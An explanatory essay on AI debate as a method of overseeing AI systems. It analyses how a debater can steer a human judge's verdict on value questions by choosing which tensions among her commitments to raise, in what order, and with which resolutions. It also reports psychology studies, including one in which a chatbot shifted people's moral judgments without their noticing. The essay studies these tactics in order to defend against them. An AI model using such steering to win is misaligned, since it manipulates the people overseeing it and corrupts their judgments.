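# Safeguards for AI debate when debaters use inconsistencies in a judge's values

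## How can pointing out inconsistencies steer a judge's verdict?

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems that know more or reason better than the people who oversee them. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, here a human, picks the winner. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method as a way to train such systems. The winner is rewarded, so over many debates the systems learn whatever style of argument wins.

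Most people hold some moral views that conflict with each other. When a debate is about values, a debater can point out a conflict between two of the judge's views and urge the judge to resolve it in the way that favours its side. The conflict may be real, but people can often resolve such conflicts in several ways, some of which support one answer and some the opposite one. A debater that chooses which conflict the judge considers, and when, may in effect be choosing the verdict. Five rules might limit this: randomizing the order in which conflicts come up, requiring debaters to argue both ways of settling each one, letting judges put some views off limits, restricting cross-examination, and reporting conflicts without settling them.

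### The debate game

In the version that Irving and colleagues describe, both AI systems answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. The judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so one side's gain is the other's loss. The debaters choose their own answers, and may choose the same one, so neither has to defend a falsehood. The scheme assumes that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

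Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing a holiday. One debater says Alaska and the other says Bali. The judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer, until the first debater points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge only has to follow this one line of argument to its end, because a debater with a better reply would have used it. The judge doesn't have to think of passports or compare every destination on every count. Irving and colleagues picture all possible arguments as a huge tree, and a debate as a single path through it. Because two strong opponents have chosen the path, it is evidence about the whole tree.

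Irving and colleagues support this with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to compute. A judge with limited computing power who can only check a single proposed answer can settle problems in the class NP. With two debaters who play perfectly, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, which includes finding perfect play in games of limited length. They stress that this is an analogy and that human judges may fall short of it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) makes a simpler argument for debate: an opponent brings out information that a judge would miss by looking at an answer alone.

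Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one assigned answer. Two papers describe benefits of debate on questions with known correct answers. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reviews experiments in which judges did better with debate than with consultancy when the consultant had the wrong answer half the time. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that debates about scientific and technological discoveries helped people correct themselves.

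### What changes when the question is about values

In a factual debate, an honest debater hopes to find inconsistencies. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, expect a good judge to follow arguments she could not have invented and check whether those arguments are consistent, both internally and with facts she can look up. For example, if a witness makes two statements about a train that cannot both be true, at least one is false, and someone can check them against the timetable.

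A judge's commitments are the value judgments and principles she accepts when the debate begins. A tension is a set of commitments that she cannot all follow in the case at hand. She must either give up at least one of them or live with the conflict, but she has no deadline for resolving it. Logic alone does not determine which one she should give up.

The lack of an answer key also makes the problem hard to study. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, built a formal model that scores a debate by the distance between the winning answer and the true one. They would like debate to handle questions such as which of two immigration policies is more socially beneficial, but scoring that debate would first require someone to specify the true answer. Irving and Askell advise starting with domains where the experimenters know the answer and the judge doesn't.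 Researchers have mostly done so, according to *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own* (2025), which is an exception because it uses subjective questions. *AI safety via debate* listed experiments on moral questions with a biased judge as future work, but no experiment seems to have measured how a debater's choice of which tensions to point out affects a human judge's verdict on a question of value. The argument that follows therefore relies on logic, a formal model of how one person reasons, and debates about facts.

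One candidate for the missing standard is reflective equilibrium, the state a person reaches by adjusting principles and particular judgments until they fit together. Irving and Askell describe a version of it as the answer people would give if they had all the relevant knowledge, unlimited time to think, and help in avoiding their biases. They add that it is unclear whether this is well defined for actual humans. The worry for debate is that there may be several equilibria, and the sequence of adjustments may determine which one the judge reaches.

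### A judge with four commitments

An invented case makes this concrete. Should a health service end a costly treatment for a few current patients in order to fund prevention that saves more lives? The judge comes to the debate with four commitments:

- (a) Every life counts equally.
- (b) People in danger before us have first claim.
- (c) Public money should save the most lives.
- (d) Treatment once begun must not be withdrawn.

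Each sounds reasonable, and many people would agree with all four, but in this case they conflict in three ways. Giving the current patients first claim (b) treats their lives as worth more than the lives that prevention would save, which conflicts with a. It also conflicts with spending the money where it saves the most people (c). Saving the most people means withdrawing a treatment, which conflicts with d.

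The judge can resolve all three tensions by dropping only some of the commitments. A minimal repair is a set of commitments whose removal resolves every tension, but where restoring any one of them brings some tension back. There are three minimal repairs. Dropping b and d leaves a and c, which together imply a yes verdict (end the treatment and fund prevention). Dropping b and c leaves a and d, which imply no because d rules out ending the treatment. Dropping a and c leaves b and d, which also imply no. Each repair drops two commitments, and consistency alone gives no reason to prefer one repair to another.

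Suppose further that the judge always resolves a given tension the same way. She gives up b when it conflicts with a, c when it conflicts with b, and d when it conflicts with c. The debaters raise all three tensions one after another, and only the order varies. If she has already given up one side of a tension, she has nothing left to settle.

| Order in which the tensions come up | What the judge gives up | What remains | Verdict |
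|---|---|---|---|
| a-b, b-c, c-d | b, then d | a and c | Yes |
| a-b, c-d, b-c | b, then d | a and c | Yes |
| c-d, a-b, b-c | d, then b | a and c | Yes |
| b-c, a-b, c-d | c, then b | a and d | No |
| b-c, c-d, a-b | c, then b | a and d | No |
| c-d, b-c, a-b | d, then c, then b | a only | Open |

Three orders lead to yes and two to no. The last one leaves the judge with only the equality of lives, which does not determine whether to move the money, and she has given up more than any minimal repair requires. So whoever sets the order picks the verdict, even though nobody lies, every tension is real, and the judge's dispositions are the same in all six rows. The yes side needs to raise a-b before b-c, while the no side needs to open with b-c.

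The problem gets worse if the debaters take turns and each raises one tension at a time. Then the side that speaks first wins, because the no side cannot recover after a-b is raised, and the yes side cannot recover after b-c. This weakens the reasoning behind the holiday example, where one path through the tree of arguments was good evidence because other paths chosen by strong debaters would have ended in the same place. With this judge, the path is mainly evidence of who spoke first. In an online comment, Irving described debate as a way to speed up a very large evaluation by letting the debaters choose where to branch instead of examining every branch. For the health-service judge, examining every branch would return yes, no and undecided.

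The results in the table depend on the judge treating each sacrifice as final. In the orders that end in no, she gives up c for the sake of b and later gives up b as well. If she then reconsidered c, only d would still conflict with it, and she is willing to drop d, so she would change her verdict. A judge who always went back in this way would say yes in all six orders. The yes side therefore has a good reply to a no-side opening, provided that it has a turn left and the judge is willing to reopen a question she thought she had settled. But going back does not always help. If three commitments each conflict with the other two, and the judge prefers the first to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first, she will have a reason to reopen the question wherever she stops.

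### The debater's four levers

The table isolates the effect of order, and *Framing as Path Dependence* (Gold and List, 2004) offers a theory of that effect. It models a person who has to decide on one target proposition, here "the service should end the treatment", and who considers background propositions on the way. For each proposition she has an initial disposition, meaning what she would say if she considered it alone. She takes the propositions one at a time. If her earlier answers already imply an answer to the next one, she accepts that answer, even against her disposition. Otherwise, she follows her disposition.

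Gold and List show that two orders can lead such a person to opposite verdicts exactly when her dispositions are implicitly inconsistent with respect to the target, meaning that one consistent set of things she would accept implies the target and another implies its negation. Given the facts of the health-service case, c implies ending the treatment and d implies keeping it. A person who starts from c accepts ending the treatment and overrules d when she gets to it, while starting from d leads her to keep the treatment and overrule c. She is simpler than the judge in the table, since whatever she considers first wins, but she has the same problem. In the model, reordering can't change the verdict of a person with no such hidden conflict.

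Gold and List use the model to explain a famous result by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. Asked about a disease expected to kill 600 people, 72% of one group preferred a programme that would save 200 for certain to a gamble on saving everyone. Another group read about the same two programmes described in terms of deaths, and 78% chose the gamble. On Gold and List's reading, describing lives saved brings one principle to mind first, and describing deaths brings up another. They add that inconsistency alone does not produce the effect. The presentation must also get people to consider the propositions in the relevant order, and they say more research is needed on when this happens. A debater who states the propositions aloud in sequence seems well placed to make this happen, but that is a guess, and the theorem does not cover it.

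In *A model of path-dependence in decisions over multiple propositions*, List (2004) concludes that whoever sets the agenda can manipulate a path-dependent decision. A working-paper version extends the point to arguments.

A debater can also choose which tensions to raise. If there is time for only one, the no side can raise b-c. The judge then drops c, and the commitments that still bear on the case, b and d, both support no. The conflict between a and b remains, but neither side has raised it. To do as well, the yes side needs two tensions, a-b and c-d, because the judge has to drop both b and d. So a short debate favours no for reasons unrelated to how strongly the judge holds any commitment.

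Selection can mislead even a judge who reasons flawlessly but is short of time, whereas order works only on a judge whose earlier answers constrain her later ones. Kovařík and Carey analyse a judge who draws correct conclusions from the evidence but will look at only a limited number of items. If the answer depends on no more features of the world than there are rounds, either debater can reveal everything relevant, and the true answer wins. With fewer rounds, this is not guaranteed. This judge's final belief depends on which items she has seen, not on their order. A debater may also combine several issues so that the judge must accept or reject them together. *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (2016), which deals with groups that vote on connected propositions, classes this as agenda manipulation and calls it a bundling attack.

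A debater can also steer the verdict through the resolution it offers. A resolution is any way of dealing with a tension, and giving up a commitment outright is the bluntest kind. For the tension between c and d, the yes side might propose that withdrawal is acceptable so long as the patients receive good care of another sort, which narrows d. The no side might propose that the rule about saving the most lives governs new spending but not running treatments, which narrows c. A thoughtful person could accept either distinction. The table held this influence constant by fixing the judge's dispositions, but real judges may have no fixed disposition for a conflict they noticed a minute ago. Tversky and Kahneman, whom Gold and List quote, claim that people who discover that their preferences shift with the framing "are often uncertain how to resolve detected inconsistencies". A ready-made resolution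 is very useful to someone in that position. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) makes the related point about evidence that an exchange can verify the right proposition and still leave the overseer with an interpretation that one party chose for strategic reasons.

A debater can also steer a judge gradually, through a series of small steps. In Plato's *Republic*, Adeimantus complains to Socrates that his listeners, being unskilled at question and answer, feel led a little astray at each step, until their former views seem to be overturned. He compares them to weak draughts players who end up trapped with no piece to move.

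A debater could attack d in the same way. The debater could point out that the service already turns some new patients away from this treatment when money is short, and that a patient it turns away dies just as surely as one whose treatment it stops. The debater could add that doctors already stop treatments that do little good, so stopping is sometimes permissible and the only question is how much good is enough. A judge who would have refused to give up d if asked directly may accept each of these points, then find that what is left of d no longer covers the case. Part of the trouble is that small doubts add up. If she is 95% sure of each of ten independent steps, she should be only about 60% sure that all ten hold. Irving and colleagues note a similar problem in debates about random processes, where a dishonest debater can choose the noise so that each step is plausible but the final result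 is extremely improbable.

### Clarification and steering

Pointing out inconsistencies can still help a judge. In most of the dialogues where Socrates asks what justice or courage is, he finds that his companions' answers conflict with other things they believe. The textbook account at LibreTexts remarks that finding out what something is not can be useful, since it narrows the possibilities. The health-service judge holds four commitments that cannot all guide this decision, and she is better off knowing it. If she drops commitment b after seeing that it treats some lives as worth more than others, she may well have improved her view. A rule that stopped debaters from raising inconsistencies would protect a judge's convictions, but it would also leave her confusions uncorrected.

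Irving and Askell think of debate as an amplifier. It helps a judge who corrects her biases once somebody reveals them to reach better judgments than she could alone, but it worsens the judgments of a judge who welcomes whatever flatters her biases. They suspect that a threshold of ability separates these two kinds of judge, but call this only an intuition.

A working line between the good and the bad case can avoid the question of which verdict is correct. Steering means moving the verdict by choosing which tensions the judge meets, in what order and with which resolution on offer, when the other side could have used the same values to get the opposite verdict. Clarification is the change that would have come about whichever side had control. The agenda effect measures the steering. Take the same question and comparable judges, let the yes side control the tensions in half of the debates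 and the no side in the other half, and subtract:

agenda effect = (share of yes verdicts when the yes side has control) − (share of yes verdicts when the no side has control)

In the worked example, which is deliberately extreme, the agenda effect is 100 percentage points because the yes side can always get a yes and the no side can always prevent one. For a milder case, suppose 40 judges in 100 would say yes with no debate, 70 after debates the yes side controls, and 60 after debates the no side controls. The agenda effect is then 10 points, the difference between 70 and 60. Debate also raises the share of yes verdicts by at least 20 points whichever side has control, and a safeguard against steering should not try to undo that shared 20-point increase.

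Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) used the same design on factual questions in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. They gave the same rhetorical devices to one side or the other in detective stories with known culprits, and the verdicts of 369 people shifted by 8.6 points toward the side that had them. This number is half the difference between the two conditions, so the figure comparable to an agenda effect would be about 17 points. The devices, such as jargon and length, had nothing to do with the judges' values.

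The measure requires many debates, because a single transcript cannot show what would have happened with the other side in control. It also misses any error that both sides' debates produce equally. For example, if the thought of identifiable patients sways every judge to the same degree whoever is speaking, the agenda effect is zero, but the verdicts may still be poor. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, treats robustness to such shared errors as a separate requirement on debate.

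Cases are hardest to classify when one side has something to hide. Suppose that the no side never mentions a-b when it has control, and that most judges who do hear about a-b are glad to have been told. The verdicts will differ a great deal between the two conditions. The agenda effect counts this difference as steering, whether the yes side pushed the judges or the no side withheld a-b from them.

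## How far does pressure to be consistent move people's values?

The judge in the health-service example gives something up every time a debater shows her a tension between her values. If real people mostly kept their values unchanged, a debater would gain little by choosing which tensions to raise. No experiment seems to have measured how people respond to such tensions in AI debates about values. The nearest evidence comes from psychology experiments that led people into a conflict between two of their own moral judgments, and from one study of a chatbot that argued with people about moral questions. People in these experiments heard only one side, so the setting is closer to consultancy than to debate.

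### What people do when they notice a conflict

Most people agree that in an emergency one should save as many lives as possible, but most also think it wrong to kill one person and use the organs to save five dying patients. Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015), in *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, tested whether thinking about the transplant case weakens the general principle. They recruited people online and asked each to judge six short stories. The last story was the transplant case for one group and a story with no moral content for the other. Everyone then used an unmarked slider to rate how far they agreed that in life-or-death situations one should "always take whatever means necessary to save the most lives".

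Nobody told the participants that their answers conflicted, and the experimenters mixed in unrelated stories and statements to hide the purpose. The transplant group still agreed less with the principle. In the first experiment, which 67 people completed, the gap was 0.79 standard deviations, which psychologists would call medium to large. In a second experiment with 117 people, a random member of the control group had about an 82% chance of agreeing more strongly than a random member of the transplant group (50% would mean no difference). An earlier experiment by Horne, Powell and Spino found a larger gap of 1.10 standard deviations. It used a case in which the only way to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people is to push a man in front of it. That experiment grew out of work on order effects, such as Schwitzgebel and Cushman's.

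Participants didn't rate the principle before they read the stories, so the change is inferred from the difference between the groups. It is also unclear what changed. Horne and colleagues concede in a note that "whatever means necessary" may not have made everyone think of killing an innocent person, so the transplant case may have shown some participants what they had been agreeing to. Lerner (2013) points to research in which people often endorse false generalizations such as "All ducks lay eggs", although drakes don't. "Always save the most lives" may be a similarly loose statement. A judge who withdraws it after hearing about the transplant has stated her values more carefully, and the values themselves may not have changed. But the debater who got her to withdraw it can still benefit if the judge then gives the number of lives less weight in a case where nobody proposes to kill anyone.

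In this experiment the conflict had only one likely resolution. Almost everyone finds the transplant wrong, so support for the principle fell. A debater who wanted to strengthen the principle would choose a different case, perhaps one where a bystander can divert a trolley from five people towards one. Horne and colleagues compared a conflict with no conflict, rather than a case that weakens the principle with one that supports it. Their result shows how strongly a single conflict can affect people's values, but does not measure the agenda effect.

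Bruneau, Kteily and Falk (2018), in *Interventions Highlighting Hypocrisy Reduce Collective Blame of Muslims*, studied attitudes that matter more outside the laboratory. They asked non-Muslim Americans to rate, from 0 to 100, how responsible Muslims in general were for the Paris terror attacks of November 2015. They first tested eight videos that they thought might reduce this blame. Five had no significant effect and two had marginal effects. The most effective was a two-minute interview in which a Muslim American woman remarked that many people blame all Muslims for what a few do, but don't blame all Christians for the Ku Klux Klan.

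The researchers then repeated the test with 582 new participants. Average blame was 30 among people who saw no video and 20 among those who saw the interview, a difference of 0.31 standard deviations. It was 40 in a third group, who saw a video that presented Muslims as collectively responsible for violence. So the interview, which exposed a double standard, lowered blame about as much as the accusatory video raised it. On this evidence, appeals to consistency work but are not unusually powerful.

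The interview contained much besides the remark about hypocrisy, so Bruneau and colleagues built an exercise that used only questions. Participants first rated how responsible they themselves, and white Americans in general, were for three massacres by white men who had acted in the name of their white identity. They rated their own responsibility at about 10 out of 100 on average. They then rated how responsible individual Muslims, such as a bank teller in Jordan, were for an attack by extremists, and finally how responsible Muslims in general were for the Paris attacks. The exercise worked better than the video and also reduced anti-Muslim attitudes and behaviour.

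Participants could have been just as consistent by blaming white Americans more, but the question order made that unlikely because they had already given their own group a low number before they reached the last question. People who rated Muslims first might feel pressure to raise the other numbers instead. Few readers will object to this result, and Kumar and May, in *Moral Reasoning and Moral Progress*, count consistency reasoning among the ways people come to better views on matters such as gay rights and eating meat. But the method's effect depends on which question people answer first, and a debater could also use it to support a bad conclusion.

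The exercise also resembles the gradual approach that Adeimantus complained about, since each question is easy to answer. Social psychologists study a related technique called "foot in the door", in which someone who has granted a small request becomes more willing to grant a larger one. Those requests are usually for favours, such as a signature or a donation, but conceding a premise in a debate is not a favour. It is an open question whether small concessions about values add up in the same way over a long debate.

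A rough calculation shows how many verdicts these shifts could change. Suppose the verdict depends on a single rating, the ratings follow a bell curve, and half of the judges start on each side of the line between yes and no. A shift of 0.31 standard deviations would change the verdicts of about 12 judges in 100, and a shift of 0.79 would change about 29. If each debater could produce such a shift in its own favour whenever it had control, the agenda effect would be twice these figures, or about 24 and 57 percentage points.

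Both figures are probably too high for a real debate. Nobody rebutted the interview or offered a second way to think about the transplant, whereas an opposing debater would. Most verdicts also rest on more than one commitment, and many questions don't split people evenly. On the other hand, every participant got the same material, while an AI debater could look for the tension that troubles a particular judge most.

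### How long the changes last

A debater only needs a change in the judge's values to last until she votes. How long it lasts still matters, because this helps distinguish a revised view from a passing mood, and because the judge will keep using her revised views after the debate.

Horne and colleagues asked their participants to return about six hours after the first session. In the first experiment, the transplant group still agreed less with the principle, by 0.59 standard deviations. The second experiment included people who rated the principle only in the later session. They had no earlier rating to be consistent with, yet those who had read the transplant case still agreed less than their control group. Among these people, the chance that a random control participant agreed more strongly than a random transplant participant was 67%, compared with about 80% among those who had also given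 a rating in the first session. About two-thirds of the original participants did not return in either experiment, though their first ratings did not differ reliably from those of the people who did.

The effect of the hypocrisy exercise seems to last much longer. In *A collective blame hypocrisy intervention enduringly reduces hostility towards Muslims*, Bruneau, Kteily and Urbiola (2020) still found an effect among participants in Spain after a month and after a year. The magazine Cosmos reported that blame had partly returned after a year but remained lower than in the control group. The effect lasted even though Islamic State attacks in Spain killed 16 people during the study.

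The effects of other interventions on the same attitudes have faded faster. In *Exploring Different Psychological Processes in a Media Intervention*, participants saw Muslims ridicule hostile comments posted under a video of a burning Muslim preschool. This reduced dehumanization of Muslims at first, but the effect was gone a month later. The contrast suggests that changes last longer when they resolve a conflict among a person's own views, but the two studies differed in many other ways that could also explain the difference.

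### A chatbot that argues about right and wrong

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to AI debate, because the persuader was a language model. The researchers recruited 53 people, with an average age of 23, at the University of Hong Kong. Each participant read eight descriptions of mildly bad behaviour, such as a manager promoting a relative who does poor work, or a teacher hitting a sleeping student's hand with a ruler. For each one, they rated how immoral the behaviour was from 1 to 9, talked with a chatbot for five minutes, and rated it again.

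In four of the eight rounds, the chatbot discussed the behaviour. It tried to lower first ratings above 5 and raise those below 5, and it chose a direction at random when the rating was exactly 5. In the other four rounds, a neutral chatbot talked about harmless subjects such as cats and dogs. Two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all eight descriptions again.

| Conversation | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
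|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Neutral subject (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The row for strictness has fewer people because many participants never gave a rating below 5. Teng and colleagues also combined both directions into one index, which measures how far ratings moved in the direction the chatbot wanted, as a percentage of the first rating. The index averaged about 9% right after the conversation and 16% two weeks later, compared with −2% and 3% for the neutral rounds. These shifts are modest, but five minutes of conversation produced them, and the cases described were everyday ones on which people could easily have had settled opinions.

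The two-week result is weaker than it looks, because high and low ratings tend to drift towards the middle of the scale when people rate something again, and the chatbot pushed in the same direction unless the first rating was exactly 5. The index counts that drift as persuasion in the rounds where the chatbot argued, while in the neutral rounds the upward and downward drifts cancel out. Teng and colleagues checked for this by comparing high ratings in the argued rounds with high ratings in the neutral rounds, and low with low. Right after the conversation, ratings had moved only where the chatbot had argued, so the immediate effect passes the check, though only narrowly for leniency (p = 0.045). But over the next two weeks the high ratings from the neutral rounds also fell, which narrowed the gap, so some of the lasting drop would probably have happened without any argument.

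The study also doesn't isolate the pressure to be consistent. The chatbot was instructed to ask for reasons, offer comparisons, and bring up mitigating or aggravating circumstances, but its instructions didn't include looking for contradictions in the participant's beliefs. The participant's first rating determined which direction the chatbot pushed, except when the rating was exactly 5, and Teng and colleagues report no separate results for that case. The study therefore doesn't compare people who started from the same view and were pushed in opposite directions. It shows that a language model can make some moral judgments harsher and others milder, but not whether the model could have produced either result on demand, which is what the agenda effect measures.

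Participants found the persuading chatbot no more or less convincing or likeable than the neutral one, which should worry anyone who expects judges to notice steering and discount it. Teng and colleagues conclude that people were unaware of the influence, though the ratings are only indirect evidence of that.

### Why many people stay where they are

According to a long tradition in psychology, arguments about consistency will do little to change people's values. Jonathan Haidt, quoted in Stanley (2019), holds that moral reasoning is "usually a post hoc construction, generated after a judgment has been reached". If so, a judge whose reason is refuted by a debater may keep her judgment and look for another reason. Horne and colleagues cite a well-known example in which people who saw evidence against their view on the death penalty often took it as support for that view, and opinions moved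 further apart.

Horne and colleagues think that a conflict among a person's own beliefs is harder to dismiss than evidence from outside. They add that someone with a strong conviction can still escape the conflict by denying that the conviction applies to the awkward case, and they expect this especially from people who have stated their convictions in public. The health-service judge might say that her rule against withdrawing treatment (d) was never about treatments this expensive. Drawing that distinction also resolves the conflict, but an observer would find it difficult to tell whether she has discovered what she meant all along or invented an excuse.

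Even long exposure to arguments moves most opinions only a little. *Philosophy instruction changes views on moral controversies by decreasing reliance on intuition* (Oktar, Lerner and colleagues, 2023) compared 137 Princeton students taking a semester of moral philosophy with 62 students who did not take the course. The analysis covered twelve controversies, including abortion, euthanasia and eating meat. On a seven-point scale, the philosophy students' answers moved about a quarter of a point more than the other students' did. The philosophy students also changed sides more often. The students chose their own courses, but the two groups started with similar views.

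In the same study, students who came to rely less on intuition changed their views more, while those who came to rely more on deliberation grew more confident but were no more likely to change their views. If this holds for judges, a debater may do better by casting doubt on an intuition than by adding arguments. In the health-service case, the yes side could suggest that the judge favours the current patients (b) only because she can picture them. Oktar and colleagues relied on students' own reports of these tendencies, so the link is suggestive at best.

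A changed judgment also doesn't always spread to related ones. In the experiment with 582 Americans, the hypocrisy interview lowered blame, but support for anti-Muslim policies was not reliably lower than among people who saw no video. In the chatbot study, the overall effect on how much punishment people wanted had vanished after two weeks, although their ratings of immorality were still changed. Teng and colleagues point out that punishment may be a separate kind of judgment and the chatbot hadn't argued about it. Still, strong pressure to be consistent should have carried some of the change over to punishment. A debate judge might likewise concede that her values are in tension and then vote as she would have anyway.

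In the Spanish study, the exercise worked best on participants who value consistency in themselves and others. An organisation that picked judges for careful, principled thinking might therefore pick the people most easily moved by arguments that point out inconsistencies. Asking candidates whether such arguments would sway them may not help much. When 938 Americans predicted how far each of the eight videos would reduce blame, they underestimated the effect of the hypocrisy interview.

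### Does consistency lead to a single answer?

Steering also requires that a judge's values can be made consistent in more than one way. If there were only one way, debaters could influence how fast she got there but not where she ended up. The health-service judge had three minimal repairs, but she held only four commitments. A real person has many more, and the connections between them might leave only one way to make them consistent.

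In 2021 the philosophers Claus Beisbart, Gregor Betz and Georg Brun published a formal model of reflective equilibrium that makes it possible to investigate this. Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, ran the model on thousands of artificial cases. The model represents a person by the set of sentences she currently accepts, C, and a theory, T, which is a set of principles. A fixed list of valid arguments determines which sentences follow from which. The model gives every combination of commitments and theory a score, relative to the commitments she started with, C₀:

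Z(C, T | C₀) = α_A · A(C, T) + α_S · S(T) + α_F · F(C | C₀)

The three terms stand for three aims:

- Account, A, is high when the commitments match what the theory implies.
- Systematicity, S, is high when a few principles imply many sentences.
- Faithfulness, F, is high when the current commitments are close to the original ones.

The weights α determine how much each aim counts, and they add up to 1. Freivogel mostly used 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness, because these weights often led to a full equilibrium. The simulated person picks the theory that scores best with her commitments, then the commitments that score best with that theory, and alternates until she reaches a stopping point. She is in full equilibrium if no other combination of theory and commitments would score higher and her theory implies exactly the sentences she accepts.

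Freivogel illustrates this with the trolley cases. A simulated person starts out judging that a judge must not frame an innocent man to save five hostages from a mob, that a bystander may divert a trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, and that a bystander must not push a man off a bridge to save five. One available principle is that a person must let five die if saving them requires killing one. It implies the first and third judgments but contradicts the second. With the usual weights, the simulated person adopts the principle and gives up the view that the bystander may divert the trolley. Keeping that view would have been more faithful to her initial judgments, but it would have required a longer theory to cover them.

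Someone who gives more weight to her original judgments and less to having a tidy theory might start with the same values and end up with different ones. A debater could try to exploit this by praising a single principle that explains everything or by telling the judge to trust her first reactions, whichever helps its side. Freivogel's model has no debaters, so the results don't show whether this would work.

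Freivogel ran 26,000 cases, each with seven sentences and a randomly generated set of arguments. In 13,621 of them, the process reached at least one full equilibrium. In 10,440 of those (77%), it could reach only one. In the other 23%, the same starting commitments, arguments and weights could lead to more than one. A debater who could influence which equilibrium the judge reached in such a case could influence the verdict, unless the judge's position on the sentence that decides it was the same in all of them.

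People who start with different commitments agree much less often. Freivogel compared pairs of people who had the same arguments but different initial commitments. Among the 2,444 pairs in which each person had exactly one equilibrium, the two reached the same equilibrium in 648, or 27%. With other weights, the figure ranged from 15%, when faithfulness had a high weight and systematicity a low one, to 34%, when systematicity had the highest weight.

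The process did bring people closer together. Only 7% of pairs started with commitments that they could have combined without contradiction, but 31% of the pairs of end points were compatible. However, 17% of the pairs that started out compatible became incompatible.

Some critics fear that reflective equilibrium can justify anything. Freivogel tested this by simulating the process on 30 sets of arguments, starting from each of the 2,186 possible sets of commitments. In a typical set of arguments, about 870 of these starts reached full equilibrium, but they led to only 22 different end points, so the process rules out a great deal. But in all 30 sets, every sentence was included in some equilibrium and its negation in another. Nearly all of that variety came from different starting commitments. Only 8 of the 30,879 individual simulations had end points that together included every sentence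 and its negation. A debater therefore can't expect to lead a judge whose starting commitments are fixed to any conclusion it likes, even if it can choose between two.

These percentages describe random networks of arguments, and there is no particular reason to think human values have the same structure. The model is also much harder to steer than a person. At each step it compares every possible theory, or every possible set of commitments, and takes the best, so the same starting point can lead to different endpoints only when two options tie and the model chooses between them at random. A judge in a debate meets tensions one at a time and has far too many commitments to compare every combination. Freivogel mentions a real application of reflective equilibrium with more than a hundred sentences, which would allow about 5 × 10⁴⁷ positions.

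The simulations test only part of the objection about path dependence. According to Freivogel, the philosophers Daniel Bonevac and Tristram McPherson argue that people can reach different equilibria because they make adjustments in different orders, or because several adjustments are acceptable and nothing selects one of them. (Others object that the method preserves whatever prejudices people began with.) The simulations test the second cause through random ties, and confirm that it occurs. They can't test the effect of order, because the model never adjusts one commitment at a time. Freivogel suggests further research on models that do, which would resemble a judge in a debate more closely.

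He replies to the critics that a unique result is too much to ask for and that several equilibria can be justified. Anyone who reports an equilibrium should also report the starting commitments, background arguments and weights that led to it. People who learn that others reached a different equilibrium may then have reason to revise their views again.

That is a reasonable defence of reflective equilibrium as an account of justification, but it does little to protect a debate judge. If her values support two equilibria equally well, the verdict from either one is justified, and a debater that controls which tensions she considers can still decide which verdict she gives.

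## Does randomizing the order of tensions help?

If a debater can win by choosing when each tension comes up, an obvious remedy is to randomize the order. No experiment seems to have tried this in an AI debate about values, but there is a good deal of research on how the order of moral dilemmas changes people's answers. It gives a rough idea of what randomizing could achieve.

### How the rule works

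The judge first writes down her commitments. Each debater then submits a sealed list of tensions among them, explaining for each one why the judge can't follow all the commitments involved. Once both lists are in, an organiser merges entries that describe the same tension and puts the combined list in random order. The debaters argue about the tensions in that order, and neither may raise one before its turn. The judge votes after the last one.

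The lists have to be final before the draw. Otherwise a debater who knew that an awkward tension was coming third could add a new one to prepare the judge for it. But fixing the lists leaves debaters less free to respond to each other. In the holiday example, the second debater mentioned the expedited passport only because the first had said that the passport would arrive late. The rule would have to allow a reply like that but forbid replies that introduce another tension, and a referee may struggle to tell them apart. Suppose the health-service judge is considering whether the claim of people in danger before us (b) should give way to saving the most lives (c). The yes side will want to argue that b treats some lives as worth more than others. That is a fair argument against b, but it also raises the a-b tension, which may not be due until later. Allowing the argument gives the yes side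 some control over the order, while forbidding it keeps a relevant point from the judge.

A stronger version of the rule uses several judges and gives them different sequences. The organisers report the verdict if it is much the same across sequences, and otherwise report that it depends on the order. This would work well in the health-service example, where the judge says yes exactly when a-b comes before b-c. Reversing any sequence changes her verdict, so trying one sequence and its reverse would be enough to expose the problem.

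### Order effects on philosophers

Both versions are worth using only if order affects real people's judgments. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested professional philosophers and two comparison groups on pairs of dilemmas, varying which dilemma came first. One pair was the two familiar trolley cases: pushing a man into the trolley's path (Push) and diverting the trolley towards one person (Switch). Among philosophers who read Push first, 73% gave the two actions the same moral rating, compared with 54% of those who read Switch first. People tend to condemn Push in either position, and many who have just condemned it go on to judge Switch equally harshly.

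The participants then considered the doctrine of double effect, which holds that killing someone as a means to saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect of saving them. Philosophers often use the doctrine to explain why Push is worse than Switch. Among the philosophers in the study, 46% of those who had read Push first endorsed it, compared with 62% of those who had read Switch first. Some of them apparently adjusted their view of the doctrine to fit the answers they had just given.

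Training in ethics didn't help. Among participants with doctorates in ethics, the share who rated Push and Switch the same was 75% or 50%, depending on the order (Schwitzgebel 2011, *The Instability of Philosophers' Judgments about Hypothetical Moral Scenarios*). Order also mattered for other kinds of dilemma, such as whether snatching a drowning person's life vest is worse than failing to offer him one.

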